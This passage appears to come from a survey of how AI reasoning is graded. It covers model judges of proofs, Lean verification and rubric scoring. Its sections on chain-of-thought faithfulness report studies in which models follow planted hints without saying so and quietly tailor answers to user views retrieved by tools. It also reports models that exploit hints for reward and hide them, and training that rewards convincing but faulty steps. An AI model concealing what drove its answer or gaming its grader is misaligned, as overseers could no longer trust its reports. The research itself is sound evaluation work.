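About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, much as a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty working. These flawed explanations matter little if a benchmark reports only a pass rate, but they would often mislead a developer who uses the judge's comments to find out what went wrong.

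GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions or notation. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a sound proof but accepted 62% of the faulty ones. These error rates are probably higher than on an ordinary mix of proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that received different verdicts when a model graded them repeatedly.

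### Why the studies disagree

Differences in difficulty explain part of the gap between GPT-5's near-human result and the results of later, stronger judges. The Open Proof Corpus consists mostly of secondary-school competition problems, while QEDBench uses university problems and AdvancedMathBench uses proofs selected for being hard to judge. A judge's accuracy on one collection is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

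Agreement between graders also depends on the grading scale. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, and two annotators graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. Two graders who notice the same gap will both call a proof incorrect, but one may deduct one point and the other three.

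Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa in which a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigned points to parts of the proof. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. Planted errors may be harder to spot than the mistakes models usually make, because everything around them is correct.

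A binary verdict avoids arguments over how many points to deduct but makes the pass mark more important. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses three collections of human-graded olympiad proofs. One is IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues released with the answer and proof benchmarks described earlier. Two of the collections have marks from 0 to 7, and Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 as correct in their main results. A judge that accepts a proof with a mark of 6 is therefore counted as wrong, although some benchmarks would pass that proof. QEDBench uses a cutoff of 0.9, so it accepts some proofs with small gaps.

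The prompt can change a judge's verdicts as much as the choice of model. Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected. Averaged over the prompts, it ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt demanding a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% by making the model reject many sound proofs. One possible reason is that a judge working step by step overlooks a later part of the argument that resolves an apparent problem.

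By contrast, changing the marking instructions had almost no effect in QEDBench. One set asked for sound reasoning by an expert's standards, and the other also penalised solvers for using advanced theorems they had not derived. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first set and 0.67 under the second. This doesn't show that prompts are unimportant, because the experts had graded everything by the first set, so a judge that followed the second perfectly might have agreed with them less. The two sets also differed in which methods they accepted, while the prompt that hurt GPT-5.2 changed how the judge went through the proof.

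Naik and colleagues used prompts to improve small models as judges. On average, small models' rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 points higher than that of leading models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small models often repeated a faulty argument and approved it, or filled in a missing argument without noticing that the proof lacked it. One prompt used the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

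With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found the error at least once in 137 of 140 faulty proofs. But some of the prompts, used alone, led it to reject more than a third of the sound proofs. The final method therefore makes 12 calls with a mixture of general and specialised prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On ProofBench, one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three runs gave the same verdict from 76.8% to 92.0%. The prompts came from a search on IMO-GradingBench, so the gain on ProofBench is good evidence that they work more widely.

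### When a reference solution helps a judge

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of 1,200 responses, which six models gave to 160 questions in business and finance and 40 in mathematics and reasoning. Every judge agreed more with the human graders when it was given a correct solution written by a person. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with such a solution than GPT-4o did without one.

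A human reference helped mainly on questions that the judge couldn't answer itself. GPT-4o answered 68% of the business questions correctly. When it got a question wrong and then used its own answer as the reference, its kappa for choosing the better of two responses was 0.14, little better than chance. On questions it could answer, a human reference usually made no significant difference.

Reference answers that contained an error made judges reject correct responses, and were worse than reference answers to unrelated questions. Such errors are a practical danger, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 model-written references in the older MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. Model-written references checked by people worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so a designer can save time by checking solutions rather than writing them.

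Dekoninck and colleagues found much less benefit from giving judges the official solution to a competition problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, while o3's rose from 83.1% to 85.9%. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for R1-Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker judges. The researchers considered none of the gains significant.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b as an automatic grader for training their proof-writing model. When the grader already had a marking scheme, adding a reference solution increased its average error from 1.19 to 1.26 points, on a measure that compares each solution's mark with the average for the same problem. The errors are differences from Gemini 3 Pro's marks, so the result shows only that the reference solution moved gpt-oss-20b's marks slightly further from Gemini 3 Pro's.

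These results are consistent if a reference helps mainly by revealing the correct answer. In the finance questions, the judge can compare the response's answer with the reference's, which is easier than working one out. A judge given the shop's correct profit of $240 can reject $340 without doing any arithmetic. But the response with cancelling errors also ends in $240, so the judge still has to detect that 30 × 24 is not 710. Errors in proofs usually pose the same problem, because the judge already has the statement to be proved, and a reference that takes another route may not help it find the faulty step.

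Part of the benefit that Krumdick and colleagues found may also come from their grading rules. They told the human graders to mark responses against the reference, even if the graders thought it was wrong, and to reject any response whose intermediate steps disagreed with it. A judge given the same reference is therefore more likely to reproduce the graders' verdicts, including any unfair ones.

Ospanov and colleagues gave judges either both the reference and the marking scheme or neither, so their results don't show how much each helps on its own. Providing both raised the models' average agreement with experts by 0.06, though some smaller models did worse. Much of the gain could come from the marking scheme, since a judge can't know how many points to deduct for an omission without one.

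For a numerical business problem, it makes sense to give the judge a checked reference. For longer reasoning, the designer can have experts grade a sample of responses, then have the judge grade the same sample with and without the reference and compare its grades with theirs.

### Models trained to grade

A process reward model scores each step of a solution to a problem, giving low scores to steps that look faulty. The name comes from its use in training, where it rewards another model for sound steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the approach well known and introduced PRM800K, a large collection of steps that people had labelled. Math-Shepherd, another early process reward model, avoided human labels by having a model continue from each step and checking how often it reached the right answer. These labels cost less than human ones, but a faulty step can get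 a good label if it doesn't spoil the answer.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these models find different kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted mistakes, such as contradictions, missing conditions and false claims stated with confidence, into correct solutions from PRM800K. The 6,216 test cases average 13.4 steps, about two of them faulty. People scored 83.8 out of 100. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open step scorer, reached 68.2, and Gemini-2-Thinking, a general model acting as a judge, led all 25 models with 68.8.

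Part of the gap arises because PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors. People scored 80.2 at flagging these steps, and the Qwen scorer 50.4. A redundant step can be valid, so designers of a reasoning benchmark may not want to penalise it. The gap was smaller on the tests of soundness, where people scored 84.3 and the Qwen scorer 73.9.

A high score on one part of the test can also be misleading. The 165 cases that contain several correct solutions to the same problem have no errors to find, so a grader does well by accepting everything. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 100 there but only 49.4 on soundness. These results are from early 2025 and don't describe today's best graders, but a designer testing a new grader should still include both sound and faulty steps.

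More recent work trains graders to judge whole proofs and explain their verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on human verdicts, raising its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding it for reaching the right verdict and for finding the same errors as the experts. Most of the difficult proofs they collected were faulty, which at one stage made the grader so strict that it accepted only 56.8% of sound proofs. They corrected this by adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' comments.

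On 94 proofs not used in its training, the finished grader accepted 79.4% of the sound ones and rejected 85.0% of the faulty ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. The sample is small, and the training proofs came from the same benchmark, so the advantage may shrink on other material. The result still suggests that a grader trained on a few thousand expert annotations can outperform a larger general-purpose model.

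### What grading errors do to a score

Small errors on individual steps add up over a long solution. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and a solution passes only if none of its steps has a flag. If the false alarms are independent, a perfectly sound solution with 20 steps passes with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A model that never made a mistake would therefore score 82% with 10-step solutions, 67% with 20 steps and 45% with 40, so a model loses marks for dividing the same argument into smaller steps. To pass 95% of sound 20-step solutions, the judge could wrongly flag only about one step in 390.

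A second judge can help by reviewing the flags. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 2% and its mistakes are independent, both judges will flag only one sound step in 2,500, and 99% of the sound solutions will pass. Running the same judge again helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Kong and colleagues' grader accepted 81.4% of sound proofs in a single run and 79.4% in all eight runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have accepted only about 19% in all eight.

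The opposite problem is a judge that passes too many faulty solutions. If a designer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the overall score. Let

- s be the true share of responses that are sound,
- q be the share that the judge passes,
- Se, the sensitivity, be the share of sound responses that the judge passes,
- Sp, the specificity, be the share of faulty responses that the judge rejects.

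The responses that pass are the sound ones the judge recognises and the faulty ones it misses, so

q = s × Se + (1 − s)(1 − Sp)

Solving for s gives

s = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a judge passes half of the responses (q = 0.50), with sensitivity Se = 0.95 and specificity Sp = 0.80, the true pass rate is s = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, which is 10 percentage points below the reported rate. In QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 has q = 0.722, Se = 0.877 and Sp = 0.604, which gives s = 0.68 and matches the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

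The formula works only if the judge is better than chance (Se + Sp > 1) and the expert labels used to measure Se and Sp are right. The judge must also make mistakes at the same rates on the benchmark as in the sample used to measure those rates. In AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues' grader passed 64.5% of GPT-5.5's proofs for undergraduate problems. With the grader's measured Se of 79.4% and Sp of 85.0%, the formula would raise this to 77%. But those rates come from proofs chosen because they were hard to judge, so the corrected figure isn't reliable.

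Se and Sp can also differ between the models under test. Suppose a judge passes half of the responses from each of two models and has Se = 0.95 for both. If the second model's faulty solutions are more convincing, Sp might be 0.80 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. Their true pass rates would then be 40% and 18%. Anyone comparing models should therefore measure the judge's Se and Sp separately for each model, or at least check that they are similar.

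The sample must also be large enough. With 50 faulty responses, an estimate of 0.80 for Sp has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91. In the example above, the corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from about 30% to 48%, even if q and Se are exact. The correction removes the judge's average bias but doesn't change individual verdicts, so a developer can't use it to identify which solutions are faulty.

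### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the stated assumptions or results already proved. A proof with a gap fails, so no one has to judge whether an omission is acceptable, and convincing prose has no effect on the result. If the proof adds no assumptions of its own, a successful check establishes the formal statement far more securely than an expert or a model judge could.

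Lean's check does not establish that the formal statement matches the original question. For the shop problem, Lean can confirm that 30 × 24 + 10 × 12 − 40 × 15 = 240. If a model wrongly assumes that all 40 items sell at $24, Lean will also confirm that 40 × 24 − 40 × 15 = 360. Someone still has to check that the expression represents the shop's profit. A benchmark that uses Lean should therefore supply formal statements that people have checked and leave only the proof to the model.

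Requiring Lean also changes what the benchmark measures. The model has to use the language and its library of existing results, and spell out steps that a human reader would accept without comment. A model may write a good argument in English but fail to produce a version that Lean accepts. And a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the steps in a written solution are sound, because the two may take different routes.

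In 2025 this extra work made a large difference. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that human graders accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written proofs on 114 problems from a university mathematics competition. The best openly available formal prover at the time, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the full benchmark, PutnamBench. Seed-Prover, a private system that worked through problems in many rounds, reached 50%. These figures are now out of date, and AI systems have since written Lean proofs of open problems in research mathematics.

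Before Lean can check a proof written in English, the proof has to be translated into Lean's formal language. Naik and colleagues (2026) say automatic translation still struggles with the variety and ambiguity of ordinary mathematical prose. If a translated proof fails, the error may be in the original argument or in the translation, and a person or a model judge has to find out which. For now, Lean is a better grader for benchmarks that ask for a formal proof from the start than for those that ask for a solution in English.

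## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

A high step score can support the claim that the model can write a sound argument for its answer, which requires valid steps. It can also support the stronger claim that the model reached its answer by that argument, but only if the steps are faithful as well as valid.

Suppose the shop problem comes with a note from the owner, who remembers a profit of $240. A model copies that figure and then writes five correct lines that lead to it. Its steps are valid but unfaithful, because they don't show how it got the answer. The earlier response that gave 340 has an invalid last step, but its steps are faithful because the model really did make that subtraction error. A person, a model judge or a proof checker would rate the copied answer higher, and none of them could detect that it came from the note.

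Researchers can't simply look up how a large model reached an answer, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question or the steps and checking what happens to the response.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researcher asks a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted biases in prompts, for example by arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. The models followed the biases but never mentioned them in their chains of thought.

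In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, using six types of hint. They had another model check whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to the news summary *Reasoning for No Reason*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it seemed to rely on one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models could answer by copying the hint, so the rates may differ on problems that need several steps.

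Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one suggested by a written hint. Young then measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a keyword search backed by three other model judges.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
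|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ mainly because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also affects the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first when Claude Sonnet 4 judges the reasoning, at 98.9%, but seventh by keyword search, at 68.3%.

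In Young's study, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and the model may have changed. A single faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the rule for counting a mention.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the traces did and none of the replies. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but replies also leave out most of the trace. Either way, a benchmark that can collect only written solutions will miss many influences that a trace would reveal.

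Newer models still leave information that influenced their answers out of their written reasoning, especially when they find that information in a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's views. They checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

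All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the views from raw emails or browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points. A business benchmark with a folder of case documents has the same weakness. If an email in the folder shows which conclusion the manager wants, a model may adopt it and present only the supporting figures.

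### Changing a step

Hint tests show whether a model reports an influence, but not whether its answer depends on the steps it wrote. Researchers test that by changing the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in four ways with a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the steps, or replaced them with dots.

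In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four televisions. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it then got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The 6% followed from the altered step, as we would expect if the model was using its working.

The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without steps, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so steps had much less room to help in science. Rewording the steps hardly affected accuracy, and dots did not raise it. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the steps mean, not from their exact wording or length.

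*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found an even sharper contrast within one older model, GPT-3.5. The researchers either replaced the model's written steps with correct or corrupted ones, or kept its steps and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

| Task | Own steps | Correct steps | Corrupted steps | Own steps and a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
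| Adding long numbers | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 22.8% |
| GSM8K word problems | 74.2% | 100% | 1.8% | 74.6% |

In the addition task, the steps had almost no effect on the answer, while the user's suggestion had a large one. On GSM8K, the reverse was true, but the perfect score with correct steps suggests that the model may simply have copied the answer from their last line.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) shows how much a stated final answer can distort tests that corrupt the written steps. Corrupting the last third of complete GSM8K solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the final-answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also tested solutions with sound steps but a wrong final answer. Models with 7 billion parameters almost always got these problems wrong. Phi-4, with 14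 billion, gave the stated wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so about 1% of the time.

So in the shop problem, a small model shown five correct lines and "The answer is 340" will probably repeat 340. This shows how the model reads a finished solution, but not how it would have produced one. Garcia recommends testing the model on the question alone, recording where the solution states its answer, and corrupting each part of the solution in turn.

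Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, removed the final line by cutting the solution off right after the altered step, then made the model continue. They used problems the model had originally answered correctly. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively, so it relied more on the written steps when the problems were harder for it.

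The type of error also differed between the tasks, but this explains little of the pattern. When the error was a changed number in both, the model still followed it 64.5% of the time on the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the GSM8K rate. The 40.9% figure may be somewhat too high, because human readers disagreed with many of the automatic labels on those tasks.

In the remaining cases, the model either pointed out the error or continued as if it were not there. Both lead to the right answer, but only pointing out the error shows that the model took the step into account. Judges found the two hard to tell apart, and labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of these responses as ignoring the error, depending on the prompt. If we replace 720 with 750 in the shop solution and the model still gets 240, it may have ignored the written steps or checked them carefully.

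Several current models seem to depend very little on any single step. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from a model's solution and checked whether the answer changed. They also tested how often the model could recover the answer from one sentence. The table shows results on GSM8K.

| Model | Removing a step changes the answer | One step is enough for the answer |
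|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decorative, but the test doesn't support so strong a claim. If we delete "30 × 24 = 720" from the shop solution, the next line still says "720 + 120 = 840", so the result is still available. A capable model can also work out the missing step from the question. Kimi K2.5's results show that steps can matter together even when no single step matters alone. It solved 96% of the problems with a chain of thought but only 2% without one.

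The high figures are also hard to interpret. A model that finds grade-school problems easy should usually recover from one missing line, but o4-mini almost never did. This may be because of how it handles incomplete solutions, not because it needed every step.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written steps in most tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports the opposite for the models it tested. It also describes a 2024 replication of Lanham and colleagues' work, in which a corrected measure of faithfulness closely tracked accuracy. The measure may therefore have captured how capable a model was rather than how faithful its steps were.

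A benchmark can make the answer depend more on the written steps by changing how it asks for them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared an ordinary chain of thought with a method in which the model splits the question into parts and answers each one separately. Mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the final answer more often when the model answered the parts separately than when it wrote an ordinary chain.

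Researchers can also change the facts that a response presents as decisive, as *Position* (2026) describes. For example, if a model recommends closing a shop because the rent is too high, an evaluator can halve the rent, keep everything else the same, and ask again. If the model still recommends closing, the rent was probably not the deciding reason. This test doesn't require the model to continue from a mistake it didn't make, but each change has to be large enough that it should alter the conclusion.

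### What silence about a hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short explanation can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a model may omit the hint and still use the steps it writes. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left the hint out of their chains of thought in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. In one of their other tests on these cases, replacing the steps with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time in some.

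They also measured how the hint reached the answer. They took the steps that a model had written with the hint and placed them after the original question, without the hint. The effect that passes through the steps is

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the steps written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the original steps)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was above zero for every model and task, even though the steps didn't mention the professor. The steps therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterward. However, some of the effect may come from the problem Garcia identified, which is that the model can copy the hinted answer if the steps written with the hint end by stating it.

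Their remaining argument rests on repeated sampling. With 16 attempts per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the model's accounts are incomplete, not unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint only once in eight attempts, independently each time, would reach

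1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

A benchmark usually grades one response, and seven out of eight would still leave the hint out. For other kinds of hint, the rate stayed almost flat as the number of attempts grew. Zaman and Srivastava see this as evidence against random variation, but a very low starting rate would also look almost flat over 16 attempts. Only 36% of the mentions their judge flagged were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. The results of the other tests still held when the researchers excluded every response that contained words from the hint.

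The two sides are answering different questions. Hint tests show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer, so a grader can't treat it as a complete account, but Zaman and Srivastava show that such an omission doesn't prove the steps had no effect. Neither result would justify concluding that the model that copied $240 from the owner's note had worked out the profit. Even if its steps led another model to $240, they still wouldn't show where the figure came from.

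### The case for scoring steps anyway

Nwadike and colleagues accept that written steps can be unfaithful but don't think this is a reason to go back to scoring only answers. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of most leading models, so text and records of tool use are the only evidence of process they can collect from every model. This evidence also helps developers find errors, which a final score can't do. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want faithfulness measured and reported so that researchers can improve it.

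One proposal distinguishes three levels of evidence. A benchmark at level 0 reports only whether answers are correct. At level 1 it also publishes the steps but doesn't check them, and at level 2 it measures whether the steps are valid. The proposal also recommends testing faithfulness where possible, using a measure called the intervention faithfulness rate. For each problem, an evaluator makes several changes to steps that should affect the answer and records the share of changes that alter it as expected. The rate is the average of these shares over all problems.

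For the shop problem, one change might replace 720 with 750, which should change the answer to 270. Another might replace the cost of 600 with 500, which should change the answer to 340. A model that answers 270 in the first case, but corrects the cost and answers 240 in the second, scores one half.

This score penalises the model for catching a mistake, which most users would want it to do. Basu and Chakraborty also found that models which depended more on their steps were more easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. An evaluator should therefore report explicit corrections separately. Changing something the model can't recompute, such as a sales figure returned by a tool, also helps. Nwadike and colleagues include this among their possible changes. A model that relies on its written steps should then use the new figure, because nothing else in the problem contradicts it.

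Nwadike and colleagues make a good case for collecting written steps and testing them. Their argument doesn't establish that untested steps show how a model reached its answer, and they themselves class such steps as weak evidence. They also say that validity supports claims about reasoning ability more directly than faithfulness does.

A simpler check, comparing the written reasoning with the final answer, can at least catch open contradictions. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to make this comparison for models answering questions about images. In one example, the answer was correct but did not match the reasoning. A mismatch like this is a clear warning sign. But a model that copied an answer can still write steps that lead to it, so a match is weak evidence that the steps show how the model reached the answer.

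### Training on scored steps

Once developers use step scores as a training target, a model can raise its score by reasoning better or by writing more convincing steps. The judge from the earlier example passes 95% of sound solutions and 20% of faulty ones. If 40% of a model's solutions are sound, 24% of those the judge rewards are faulty. Training on these rewards reinforces whatever made the faulty solutions convincing as well as the habits that produced sound ones.

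A prompt can make steps look more careful without making the answer depend on them. Basu and Chakraborty had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the sentiment of film reviews and told it to explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A grader who rewards explicit justification might well have preferred the longer responses.

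Direct evidence would come from training a model on step scores, then using a different grader to measure validity and changing the steps to measure faithfulness. The nearest results involve other kinds of training and are mixed. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues (2026) in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Bao and colleagues found that fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened the link between steps and answers in older models. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both learned to reason through trial and reward, depended on their steps far more than most of the other models Basu and Chakraborty tested. This result compares different models, so it is weaker evidence about training than measuring the same model before and after.

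Final-answer scoring also has an incentive problem, since a model can earn the reward whatever steps it writes. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

Rewarding faithfulness directly could teach models to pass the tests without showing how they reached their answers. Zaman and Srivastava warn that models trained to mention planted hints may learn to mention only those hints and not the influences that matter in real use. *Position* suggests using tests with altered questions as a training target. Nwadike and colleagues also cite a method that rewards steps for influencing the answer, which improved results on GSM8K. These targets are harder to meet through wording alone, but a model could still learn which kinds of change the researchers make.

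A benchmark designer can keep the score reliable by keeping one grader and some problems out of training. If training raises a model's pass rate by 20 points with the grader used in training but by only 5 points with human experts, most of the improvement is probably in how the steps look to that grader.

### Sound proofs and hidden methods

Unfaithful steps don't invalidate a test of proof writing, because whether a proof is sound doesn't depend on how its author found it. A mathematician may guess a result from a few examples and only then look for an argument, and the published proof leaves out the guesswork. If a model does the same and every step is valid, it has done what the test requires. Memorisation is still a concern, but using new problems addresses it better than testing for faithfulness would.

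The same reasoning applies to a business report if the client only needs a sound justification that someone can check. It does not apply if the benchmark's makers claim that the model reached its conclusion by analysing the figures. A model that copied $240 from the owner's note has still written a sound solution, but its response is no evidence that it would find the right profit without the note or question a wrong figure in it. The makers could test whether the model can do the calculation unaided by removing the note and changing the prices. To claim that it also did this calculation when it had the note, they would have to show that its answer depended on the steps and not on the note.

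## Analysis tasks with no single correct route

In much legal, medical, financial and research work, the written argument is the product or a large part of it. A patient's next doctor needs the reasons for a treatment as well as its name, and a court expects a lawyer to support a claim. A benchmark for such work has to require the reasoning, because an answer without it is incomplete.

In analysis, competent experts can read the same evidence differently and reach different conclusions. For example, one surgeon may recommend an operation and another waiting, and both may be able to defend their advice. Calculations can also have several valid routes, but those routes all lead to the same number.

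German law students learn to name the rule in question, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and only then state the result (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026, *BenGER*). Graders mark the whole solution, partly because fluent prose can hide a missing application step.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute in which a family sues an insurer over a death and the court dismisses the claim. Final-answer scoring gives the same mark to two responses that predict the dismissal, even if only one examines whether the death was an accident under the policy and is therefore more useful to a lawyer.

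An answer can cite a real source and still misstate it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a US appeals rule for a 30-day deadline. The rule exists and covers the subject, but the answer states it too broadly, because the deadline is 60 days when the federal government is a party.

### The LSAT without a thinking phase

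Some tests of legal reasoning don't require written arguments. The LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, has multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments and the meaning of longer passages. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 77 questions from an exam released after their training data ended, and on 1,037 older questions. Ku could switch off the thinking phase, in which the model writes its reasoning trace, only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

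| Model | Questions | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 new | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77 new | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1,037 older | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,037 older | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The drops on the new exam amount to only four and six questions, so the larger set gives a better estimate. On that set, both models lost almost 4 points on logical reasoning. On reading comprehension, GPT-5 lost 2.7 points and Claude Opus 4 lost almost nothing. The true effect may be larger, because the prompt did not stop the models from writing some reasoning in the reply.

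Telling the models to reply with a single letter had almost no effect on their scores as long as they could think first. With that instruction, GPT-5 scored 98.6% on the older questions and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.8%. A test that collects only letters can therefore still measure the benefit of reasoning. But both models got about 95% of these questions right without a thinking phase, so a correct letter is weak evidence that a model needed to think first.

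The LSAT can be scored on final answers alone because its writers make sure that each question has one defensible answer. Legal memos and treatment plans usually don't have a single defensible answer, so graders need another way to score their quality.

### How a rubric turns an argument into a score

The usual method is a rubric. Experts list what a good response should contain and assign points to each item, and a judge marks each item as present or absent. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, follows this plan, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The score is

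score = points earned / maximum points available

A criterion can also carry negative points, for example for dangerous advice. These reduce the points earned but don't change the maximum.

Suppose a retailer wants to leave its shop before the lease ends. The lease allows this with six months' notice if the rent is up to date. The retailer gave notice in time but had paid one month's rent late. The landlord will certainly raise the late payment, but had accepted it in a letter. The expert who writes the rubric believes the letter settles the matter and the retailer can leave.

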